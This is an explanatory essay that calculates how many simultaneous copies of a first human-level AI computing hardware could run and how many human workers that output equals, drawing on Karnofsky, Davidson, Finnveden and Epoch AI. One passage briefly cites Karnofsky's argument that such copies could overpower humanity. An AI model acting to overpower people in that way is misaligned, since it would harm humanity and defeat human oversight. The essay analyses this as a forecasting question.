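# How Many Copies of the First Human-Level AI Could Run at Once?

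## What is being counted?

Companies train large AI models on very large numbers of computers. Once training ends, the same computers can run many copies of the finished model at once. Published estimates of how many copies of the first human-level AI could run at once are calculated from computing power, but they range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, and a few reach billions.

That gap comes partly from different guesses about future hardware and models, and partly from people using "copies" to mean different things, so we have to define the units first.

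### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the text. The training set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is 0.71 words per token.

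A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training sets these numbers, and inference is running the finished model. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the "active" parameters, for any one token. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. That sixfold uncertainty carries over to any estimate of how many copies could run.

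Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these a computer does each second. Two rules of thumb connect FLOP to tokens.

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, because the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

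Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The computer first runs the training text through the model, which takes 2 FLOP. It then works backwards to calculate how the model's error depends on the parameters and on the intermediate results. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward run, so together they add another 4 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues set out both rules, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, used the same accounting. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, by this rule.

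Both rules leave out attention, the operation that relates each new token to the text before it. Attention takes more compute as that text gets longer. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it increases the total by a fraction equal to the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values it carries from layer to layer for each token). For a model with a width of 10,000, a context of 1,000 tokens adds less than 1%, so few people worried about it in 2020. A context of 120,000 tokens doubles the compute. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, keeps the factor of 6 but includes the attention term. For an AI that works for hours with a long record of what it has done so far, the 2-FLOP rule is closer to a minimum than to an average.

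### Chips, and how much of them gets used

Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, with each number stored in 16 binary digits. With coarser 8-bit numbers, its rated speed roughly doubles, to 1,979 trillion operations a second according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. Two people who agree on the number of chips can therefore differ by a factor of two on the FLOP/s if they assume different precisions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts other chips by comparing their 8-bit ratings, which makes Nvidia's newer GB200 worth about 2.5 H100s.

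Real workloads achieve only a share of those rated speeds, called utilisation. It tends to be low for inference because the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. An H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it could do nearly 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, and generating one token requires only 2 operations per parameter. A chip serving a single stream of text would therefore leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

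The remedy is to serve many streams together. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for a few hundred streams before fetching the next, so hundreds of copies can share one set of parameters in memory. But each stream needs its own record of its context, and when contexts are long, fetching those records becomes the new bottleneck. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30% in its GPT-5 calculation.

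FLOP/s is an imperfect measure for the same reason. Epoch AI has since built an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What "human-level" means

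Most of the estimates count AI systems that could do the work of a remote worker. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, assumes a system without a body that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. The standard that matters for the count is slightly weaker, requiring that the system can do nearly any task a skilled person can do remotely.

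This definition is loose. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed reference point, since people differ enormously and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the scores. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the common name for human-level AI.) To make the comparison concrete, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing an AI and a sample of people on ten mental faculties and comparing the AI with the median person on each. An AI could pass nine of these tests and still be a poor colleague because it failed the tenth.

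Real systems do look like that. On maths benchmarks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record, Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at programming. When Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, those same two models came out on top with an average of 65%. Their successors topped Epoch AI's general index of capabilities in November 2026 and still fell short of the standard it sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

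AI systems score lower on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects from the freelancing site Upwork, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept what the AI delivers. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in the summer of 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Eight months earlier, the best system had scored 2.5%. The projects lean towards design, video and 3D modelling, so the index probably understates how well the models can do a desk job that involves only text and code, though a remote worker in the full sense would have to do those projects too.

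"The first human-level AI" has no sharp date. Some people think it has already arrived. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said so when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Others won't agree until the freelance score is near 100%. The choice of date affects how many copies could run. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, setting the threshold two years later means about six times as much new computing power to divide among the copies.

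### Copies, copy-years and human equivalents

A copy is one independent stream of work by a model. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a future model with millions of instances, each able to act on its own on an unrelated task. He is counting copies running *at once*. That number depends on how fast the hardware is and doesn't measure how long the copies keep running.

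A copy-year is the amount of work one copy does in a year. Karnofsky's much-quoted figure in Cold Takes, several hundred million copies for about a year each, is in copy-years. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million copy-years.

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how quickly the hardware can deliver 10^30 FLOP. If the training took a year, the same hardware can run about 300 million copies at once, assuming utilisation stays the same. Hardware that did the training in 100 days is 3.65 times as fast and can run more than a billion copies, but it delivers the 10^30 FLOP in only 100 days, so the total is still 300 million copy-years. A small fleet that needed ten years could run only 30 million. The number of copies running at once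 therefore varies by a factor of more than thirty for the same amount of computation.

Human equivalents measure how many full-time people it would take to do the same work. Amodei expects his instances to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so a million of them could equal ten million workers or more. An instance can also count as less than one worker if it needs far more text than a person to do the same task. The conversion only makes sense for tasks that the AI can do at all. Epoch AI estimates that there are several million "digital workers" at OpenAI, but warns that the company could not do the jobs of several million people because current models cannot do everything those jobs involve.

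### The identity, and a small example

The number of copies running at once follows from four quantities:

**copies = (available FLOP/s × utilisation) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy)**

The top line is the number of operations the hardware actually performs each second. Dividing it by the FLOP per token gives the number of tokens the whole fleet can process each second. Dividing that by the number of tokens a single copy processes each second gives the number of copies.

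Getting from copies to people takes three more quantities:

**human equivalents = copies × hours ratio × speed ÷ reasoning multiplier**

The hours ratio compares the time a copy runs with the time a person works. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) compares the hours that AI agents could log with the hours of all American knowledge workers. Speed is the copy's tokens per second divided by the assumed rate at which a person processes tokens while reading, thinking and writing. The reasoning multiplier is the number of tokens the AI needs for a task divided by the number that baseline assumes. It rises with test-time reasoning, which is spending more inference compute on a task, through longer thinking or many attempts, to get a better result.

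In an invented example, a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, for a theoretical total of 10^20 FLOP/s. At 20% utilisation, it gets 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its model has 100 billion active parameters and therefore needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the chips can process 100 million tokens a second. If each copy works at 50 tokens a second, two million copies can run at once. Over six months, they would do a million copy-years of work.

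Suppose a person processes 10 tokens a second and works 8 hours a day, while the copies run for 24. The speed ratio is then 5 and the hours ratio is 3. With a reasoning multiplier of 1, the two million copies equal 30 million people. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Copies at once | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million | 30 million |
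| 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000 | 4 million | 60 million |
| Utilisation of 5% instead of 20% | 500,000 | 7.5 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters instead of 100 billion | 200,000 | 3 million |
| 10 tokens a second per copy instead of 50 | 10 million | 30 million |
| Copies run 8 hours a day instead of 24 | 2 million | 10 million |
| Reasoning multiplier of 10 instead of 1 | 2 million | 3 million |
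| Reasoning multiplier of 100 instead of 1 | 2 million | 300,000 |

In the row on pace, slowing every copy to a fifth of its pace gives five times as many copies but the same number of human equivalents, because the fleet still processes 100 million tokens a second. (In practice, pace also affects utilisation, which the example holds fixed.) The number of copies therefore means little unless one knows how fast each copy runs. Changing the reasoning multiplier leaves the number of copies at two million but reduces the work they finish from that of 30 million people to that of 300,000.

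## Why could the computers that trained a model run so many copies of it?

The best-known answer is Karnofsky's in Cold Takes. If training takes 10^30 FLOP and each copy needs only 10^14 FLOP/s, the training compute is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. Hardware that can do that much computation in a year could run them all at once.

Karnofsky adapted both numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute human-level AI might need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He wanted to describe human-level AI arriving early, around 2036. His figure for the compute needed to run a copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training compute is about ten times the report's central estimate of what will be available that year. He noted that the central assumptions would have given even more copies. His own figures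 gave over a thousand times as many AI workers as Intel or Google has employees, which was the first step in his argument that AI systems with merely human abilities could overpower humanity.

Either input could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and because he chose them separately, an error in one may not offset an error in the other. We can make a better estimate for a language model, because the compute needed to train it and the compute needed to run it both depend on its number of parameters. This removes one of the biggest unknowns.

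### The size of the model cancels out

Suppose a model has N active parameters and trains on D tokens in T seconds. By the rule of thumb for training, that takes 6ND FLOP, so the cluster must be performing 6ND/T FLOP each second. Running the model takes 2N FLOP per token. Divide one by the other:

**tokens per second after training = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T**

N has gone. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text in the same time, needs ten times as much computing power to train and ten times as much to run, so its cluster can run just as many copies as before. The number of chips and their rated speed have gone too, because 6ND/T is the speed the cluster actually achieved. (This assumes that it will achieve the same speed when running the model, which it may not.)

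This leaves D/T, the speed at which the cluster went through its training text, multiplied by three because training on a token takes three times as much computation as running the model on one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same ratio. A company that uses as much computation to run a model as it used to train it can therefore process three times as many tokens as the training set contained.

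At 10 tokens a second, a single reader would need about 32,000 years to get through 10 trillion tokens. Developers want to finish training in months, so they have the chips work on a huge number of passages at the same time. Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) that this is equivalent to running a large number of copies in parallel. Anyone who has just trained a capable model this way must already have the hardware to run many copies of it.

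### Why the count grows with the square root of training compute

To turn this into a forecast, we need to know how much text future models will train on. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the best way to divide a fixed training budget between a larger model and more data was to use roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It outperformed much larger models such as GPT-3, and many developers then adopted the rule, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024).

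If D is 20N, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Parameters and data therefore both grow with the square root of training compute, and so does the number of tokens per second:

**tokens per second after training = √(30 × training compute) ÷ T**

If a model is trained with a hundred times the compute in the same amount of time, the cluster is a hundred times as powerful. Each copy of the model takes ten times as much compute to run, so the cluster can run ten times as many copies.

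Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, applied this reasoning to GPT-4 in 2023. He assumed that OpenAI spent 3 × 10^25 FLOP on training over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The Chinchilla rule gives 500 billion parameters for a budget of that size, so each token takes 10^12 FLOP and the cluster can process 3 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

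We can check this without counting FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 500-billion-parameter model would have trained on 10 trillion tokens, which would take one copy 32,000 years to read, as calculated earlier. To get through them in 115 days, the training computers would have to process tokens 100,000 times as fast as one copy does. Training takes three times as much computation per token as running the model, so the same computers could run 300,000 copies.

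Davidson was guessing at GPT-4's size. If the model used only 250 billion parameters for each token, the same training compute would have been enough to train it on twice as much text, and the cluster could run 600,000 copies. So for a given amount of training compute, the number of copies still depends on the model's size.

In his interview for Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), Davidson extended the estimate to 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. He assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the last, and therefore a hundred times the training compute. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the stage after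 a model has learned to predict text. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 has at most 300 billion active parameters, far below the 5 trillion in Davidson's pattern. These differences don't show that 3 million was too many, since smaller models take less compute to run, but they do mean that we can't work out the number of copies from a model's version number alone.

The same formula gives far fewer copies than Karnofsky estimated. With 10^30 FLOP, the Chinchilla rule produces a model with about 90 trillion parameters, and a cluster that trained it in a year could process 170 million tokens a second. That is enough for 17 million copies at Davidson's pace, about one-eighteenth of Karnofsky's 300 million. Both estimates use the same training compute, but Karnofsky allowed each copy only 10^14 FLOP/s, at which a model of that size would produce about one token every two seconds.

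### A minimum for the whole world

Finnveden also asked how few tokens a second the world might be able to generate. He started from an estimate that the world's AI chips had a combined speed of 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and assumed that people would want to use at least a quarter of that for human-level AI if they had it. At 50% utilisation, the largest Chinchilla-style model that this quarter could train in a year has about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then run it at about 23 million tokens a second.

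This is a lower bound because any smaller training run would produce a smaller model, which the same chips could run faster. If human-level AI needed a hundredth of that training compute, the model would have a tenth as many parameters and the chips could process 230 million tokens a second. Finnveden thought future models might write about 50 tokens a second, so the lower bound corresponds to roughly 500,000 simultaneous streams of text.

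He acknowledged that the bound is rough. A quarter of the world's computing power is probably too generous, and many chips lack the memory to run such a large model. The bound also rises as the world builds more chips, though only with the square root of their total speed.

Even so, at 23 million tokens a second, AI would do far more AI research than people if each token were worth one second of a human researcher's thinking, because the world has far fewer than 23 million AI researchers. If tokens ever became worth that much, AI would have overtaken human researchers earlier, when each token was worth much less. For example, with a hypothetical 23,000 human researchers, AI would match their output when the average token was worth a thousandth of a second of one researcher's time.

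So the first AIs to out-produce human researchers would accomplish little per token and make up for it by generating many tokens. Finnveden expected them to think for a long time about each problem, divide work into small pieces, or generate many solutions and pick the best. From the outside, the system might look like a single very clever AI.

He said this depends on whether quantity can replace quality. If it can't, human researchers will dominate until AIs reach some threshold of understanding, and will then fall behind very quickly. AI might also take over research one task at a time, which would make the average value of a token largely irrelevant.

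A later review of the post objected that "lots of mediocre thinking" might be the wrong description, because OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models had shown that extra inference compute could improve a model's answers as well as let it do more work in parallel. Finnveden replied that the description still fits a long chain of modest steps. I think he's right, at least about the arithmetic, because the tokens used to reach a better answer aren't available for other work.

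### Starting from measured speeds

One can also look up how fast a chip runs a real model instead of calculating it from theory. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a LessWrong post by devrandom, does this for Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, and a single H100 can run it at about 2,000 tokens a second across all the streams it serves. The cluster can therefore process about 48 million tokens a second.

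That makes 1.6 million copies at 30 tokens a second, or 1.2 million at 40. Both figures have circulated because the post originally mixed up the two speeds, as a commenter noticed.

This is sixteen times as many tokens per second as Davidson calculated for GPT-4, but for a much smaller model. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, only 50% more than Davidson's 10 trillion, so most of the gap must come from a shorter training time. For 3D/T to equal 48 million, the run would have to last about eleven days. Meta's cluster was very large for a model of that size, which shortens training.

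To make these calculations comparable, the last column of the table uses 10 tokens a second throughout, so its Llama figure is higher than devrandom's.

| Calculation | Training tokens | Training time | Tokens per second afterwards | Copies at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's GPT-4 | 10 trillion | 115 days | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Finnveden's lower bound | 220 trillion | 1 year | 23 million | 2.3 million |
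| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 11 days (implied) | 48 million | 4.8 million |
| Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP with the Chinchilla rule | 1,800 trillion | 1 year | 170 million | 17 million |

### Is running as efficient as training?

The formula assumes that chips achieve the same utilisation when training a model as when running it, which there is some reason to doubt. During training, the whole text is already available, so the model can process thousands of tokens together. It can process a user's request in the same way. But it has to generate its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before, and the chips then spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

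DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is a good test of the formula because its training speed and running speed are both public. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training took 3.7 days per trillion tokens on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That is 3.1 million tokens a second, so the formula predicts that the cluster could run the model at 9.4 million tokens a second.

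LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) measured how fast 96 H100s could serve DeepSeek's model to users. Some groups of eight chips only read requests, at 52,300 tokens a second per group, while the others only wrote answers, at 22,300. At those rates, 2,048 chips could read 13.4 million tokens a second or write 5.7 million.

The prediction falls between the two and is within a factor of two of both. I find this reassuring, because published estimates disagree by far more than that. But if only written tokens are counted, the predicted number of copies should be about 40% lower.

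More recent measurements suggest the same thing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed, which reading mainly depends on, but only 30% of their rated memory speed, which writing mainly depends on.

Developers have found ways to narrow the gap. A server can read one user's request while it writes another's answer, since the two jobs are limited by different parts of the chip. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it reads a request. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding roughly triples writing speed for a given number of users and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

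Long contexts reduce output more. When Epoch AI increased the input from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, with the model writing 1,000 tokens in each case, output fell to a fortieth. Most of that fall reflects the extra reading, and the total number of tokens read and written in a given time fell by a factor of less than three. Still, an AI that works on a large project may read a hundred tokens for every one it writes. A count that allots each copy 10 written tokens a second would then be much too high.

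### Do newer models still fit?

DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model. It is divided into many "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them, so most of the model's 671 billion parameters are not used for any given token. The derivation still holds, because N is the number of *active* parameters in both training and running, so it cancels. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the training half of the derivation with its own scaling formulas, which predicted 2.5 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

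The square-root formula is less accurate. It assumes the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so for a training budget like DeepSeek-V3's, about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, it predicts a training set of about 3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion, so its cluster can run nearly five times as many copies as the formula predicts.

Developers of ordinary models also use more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's rule of 20. That rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A company that expects many users would rather train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models are now consistently smaller and trained on more data than the rule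 recommends. For a given training budget and duration, using ten times as many tokens per parameter allows about three times as many copies to run.

A shortage of text, by contrast, would limit the number of copies. Under the square-root law, training data must grow tenfold for every hundredfold increase in training compute. If developers run out of useful text, they can still build larger, better models, but D stops growing, and so does the number of copies.

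### When training already runs the copies

Reinforcement learning changes the answer more, because the model has to run in order to train. It writes out many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. One commenter on devrandom's post observed that people talk about training "an" AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, when they mean hundreds of copies that play and learn together.

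DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 chips can write about 5.7 million tokens a second or train on about 3.1 million. If the chips had to write every token once and then train on it once, they would process about 2 million a second. On average, then, the cluster would be running about a third as many copies during training as it could run afterwards. Those copies would be working on training exercises and wouldn't yet be as capable as the finished model.

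This hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours. It matters more now that companies put much more compute into post-training. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for governance depend heavily on whether companies use inference compute to serve customers or to train models internally. If they use it for internal training, many copies could be running before anyone outside the company has used the model.

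Training on long tasks could also raise D. Finnveden considered a model with 100 trillion parameters that learns from hour-long exercises instead of single tokens. He calculated that a cluster able to train it in three months could process around a trillion tokens a second, enough to run 100 billion copies at Davidson's pace. But the training would take over 10^33 FLOP, thousands of times more than even Karnofsky assumed, so the number of copies is this large mostly because of the cluster's size.

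All of these estimates assume that AI will keep needing far more experience than a person does. Devrandom defended this assumption by comparing raw data. A child takes in perhaps 6 × 10^15 bits through the eyes in twenty years, while Llama 3's training text was about 2 × 10^14 bits, so today's models don't look especially wasteful with data.

But I think that's the wrong comparison, because a copy that sees as much as a person also has to process as much each second, which cancels out the extra bits. The right comparison is how long the training experience would take at the speed of one running copy, which is 32,000 years for Davidson's GPT-4 and about twenty for a person. If an AI could reach human level from twenty years of experience, and its developer fit those years into a training run of 100 days, the cluster would work at 73 times human speed. Multiplying by three gives about 220 copies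 that the cluster could run afterwards.

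## How much AI output equals the work of one person?

Davidson chose 10 tokens a second as a generous allowance for everything one person writes, says and thinks. If he had chosen 1 token a second, his 300,000 copies of GPT-4 would have been 3 million. Any count of AI workers depends on how much AI output is taken to equal one person's work. People have set this amount by counting the words a person gets through, by estimating how much computation a brain does, and by measuring how many tokens an AI spends on a job that takes a person an hour.

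We can apply all of these to the same computers. In its October 2025 estimate of OpenAI's "digital workers", Epoch AI used press reports to put the company's total capacity at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It estimated that 44% of these, or 480,000, were running models rather than training them. At realistic utilisation, those 480,000 perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, roughly an eighth of their rated 8-bit speed. GPT-5 needs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the fleet could process very roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

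Epoch AI also estimated the number from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the models brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude for a company of this kind.

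### Counting words

People type about 52 words a minute on average, or just over 1 token a second, and read about 238 words a minute, or 5 tokens a second. Thinking speed is harder to measure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens a minute, or about 1.7 a second. Epoch AI used 380 words a minute, or more than 8 tokens a second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second. Davidson used 10 words a second in his interview and 10 tokens a second in his written calculation, but that difference of about a third is small compared with the more than tenfold range of the rates above.

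At Epoch AI's rate, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. Using typing speed instead would give 570 million, but that is a strange standard for office work because it assumes people type all day without stopping to read or think.

Even a perfect measurement of inner speech would leave two problems. First, people do much of their thinking without words, for example when they picture how a part fits into a machine. Second, the division only works if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thinking. On software tasks, it needs more than a person does. A rate based on words can therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the words alone.

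### Counting the brain's computation

Some forecasters ask how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, instead of measuring language. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy and compared several ways to estimate this.

The method Carlsmith trusted most for estimating the brain's computing power starts with synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the whole brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

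He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from artificial systems that imitate the retina or the visual cortex. He also calculated an upper limit on the brain's computation from its energy supply and the minimum energy that physics allows a computation to use. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, so by Carlsmith's estimate one chip has enough computing power to match one brain. But Carlsmith assumes that the computer also has enough memory, gets data fast enough to stay busy, and runs the right software. The software is the most demanding condition, since writing it would require solving how to build human-level AI efficiently.

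In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) argues for a lower number. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15, because the higher figure seems to come from assuming that every nerve cell has as many connections as the large cells of the cortex. He also prefers the slower signalling rate, and 1 FLOP per signal instead of up to 100, because on one account a nerve cell does little more with its inputs than a few ANDs and ORs. These choices give at most 10^14 FLOP/s.

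Byrnes suspects that the real requirement is lower still, perhaps by another factor of 100, because an AI would only have to run the brain's learning methods, not imitate its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them, and the answer is the same. He thinks there is a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from early 2023, with a graphics card that does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run a human-level AI at human speed.

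However, he is describing an AI that developers have had about three years to make efficient after the method became widely known, and the first human-level AI will not have had that time. His biggest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and use brute force instead. In 2024 he raised his estimate of how much the brain stores from about 10 gigabytes to as much as 100, but kept his overall conclusion. He made the change after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books almost word for word.

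The median estimate of 108 forecasters on Metaculus was far higher, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's figure, even though Byrnes set a higher standard by requiring the AI to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did.

The brain's computing power is an odd standard for measuring the output of language models. With 10^15 FLOP/s, an estimate of that power, GPT-5 could process between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens a second, at least 200 times Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought. Only a test on real work can show how much of that text would be useful.

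### Counting tokens per task

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour workday. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day equal the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

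Epoch AI combined this range with the one from thinking speed because it didn't want to rely entirely on either. Its median was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Even a third of the median would be more than the 2.1 million people at the world's largest employer, though only for the tasks the AI could handle. The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom and exceeds the working population of any country except China and India.

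Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, made a similar estimate in chip time, working backwards from METR's results and the prices of AI output and rented chips. Milkweed found that one hour of expert work takes about half an hour of H100 time. Epoch AI's figures imply about a fifth of an hour, since 480,000 chips running all day provide 11.5 million chip-hours, or about 1.6 for each of 7 million workers' eight-hour days. The estimates differ by a factor of about two and a half, which is small for this subject, but they aren't independent because both rely on METR's tests.

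A task-based rate also depends on whether one counts only the tokens an agent writes (output) or also those it reads (input). Milkweed quotes results from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, on which AI agents used an average of 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in each eight-hour run. Counting both gives a total about sixty times as large as counting output alone. Most of the reading in a long run is rereading, because the agent goes back over its growing record at every step. A server can save the results of earlier reading and reuse them with little computation, so the actual load on the chips lies between the two counts.

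01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) ignores the computing power needed to process input. It defines an AI worker as 100 output tokens a second for 40 hours a week, or 2.9 million tokens per workday, and finds enough computing power for 6.8 million of them worldwide. Epoch AI's median works out to almost the same rate, 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, but the agreement is a coincidence. 01.me's rate is based on how fast leading agents write and was not tested against how much work they get done, so its 6.8 million is the number of copies that could run 40 hours a week.

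The task method arguably comes closest to measuring work, but it can only count tasks that AI completes. One of the cost figures that Milkweed uses covers only successful runs. If an agent fails half the time, each finished task takes twice as many tokens, and someone still has to identify the failures. METR's tasks also all involve software, which is unusually easy to check, and there are few measurements for most other jobs. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work as poorly measured, and its forecasts of electricity use depend on that number.

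### Why the answers differ

The table applies each exchange rate to OpenAI's 2025 fleet, which processes 19 trillion tokens or performs 10^25 FLOP a day. Each worker in the table works eight hours a day.

| Exchange rate | One person's workday | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 33,000 tokens | 570 million |
| Inner speech, 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 tokens | 400 million |
| Reading, 238 words a minute | 152,000 tokens | 125 million |
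| Thinking, 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Thinking, 10 words a second | 384,000 tokens | 50 million |
| METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Brain, 10^14 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP | 3.5 million |
| Brain, 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |
| Brain, 10^17 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 3,500 |

Epoch AI compares its estimate of seven million with one based on the brain, but gets the ratio wrong. It says that 10^25 FLOP a day would be enough for about 100,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s, and that this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. A brain at that speed performs 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours, so 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for about 116,000 brains. Seven million is 60 times that number, or 70 times the rounded 100,000.

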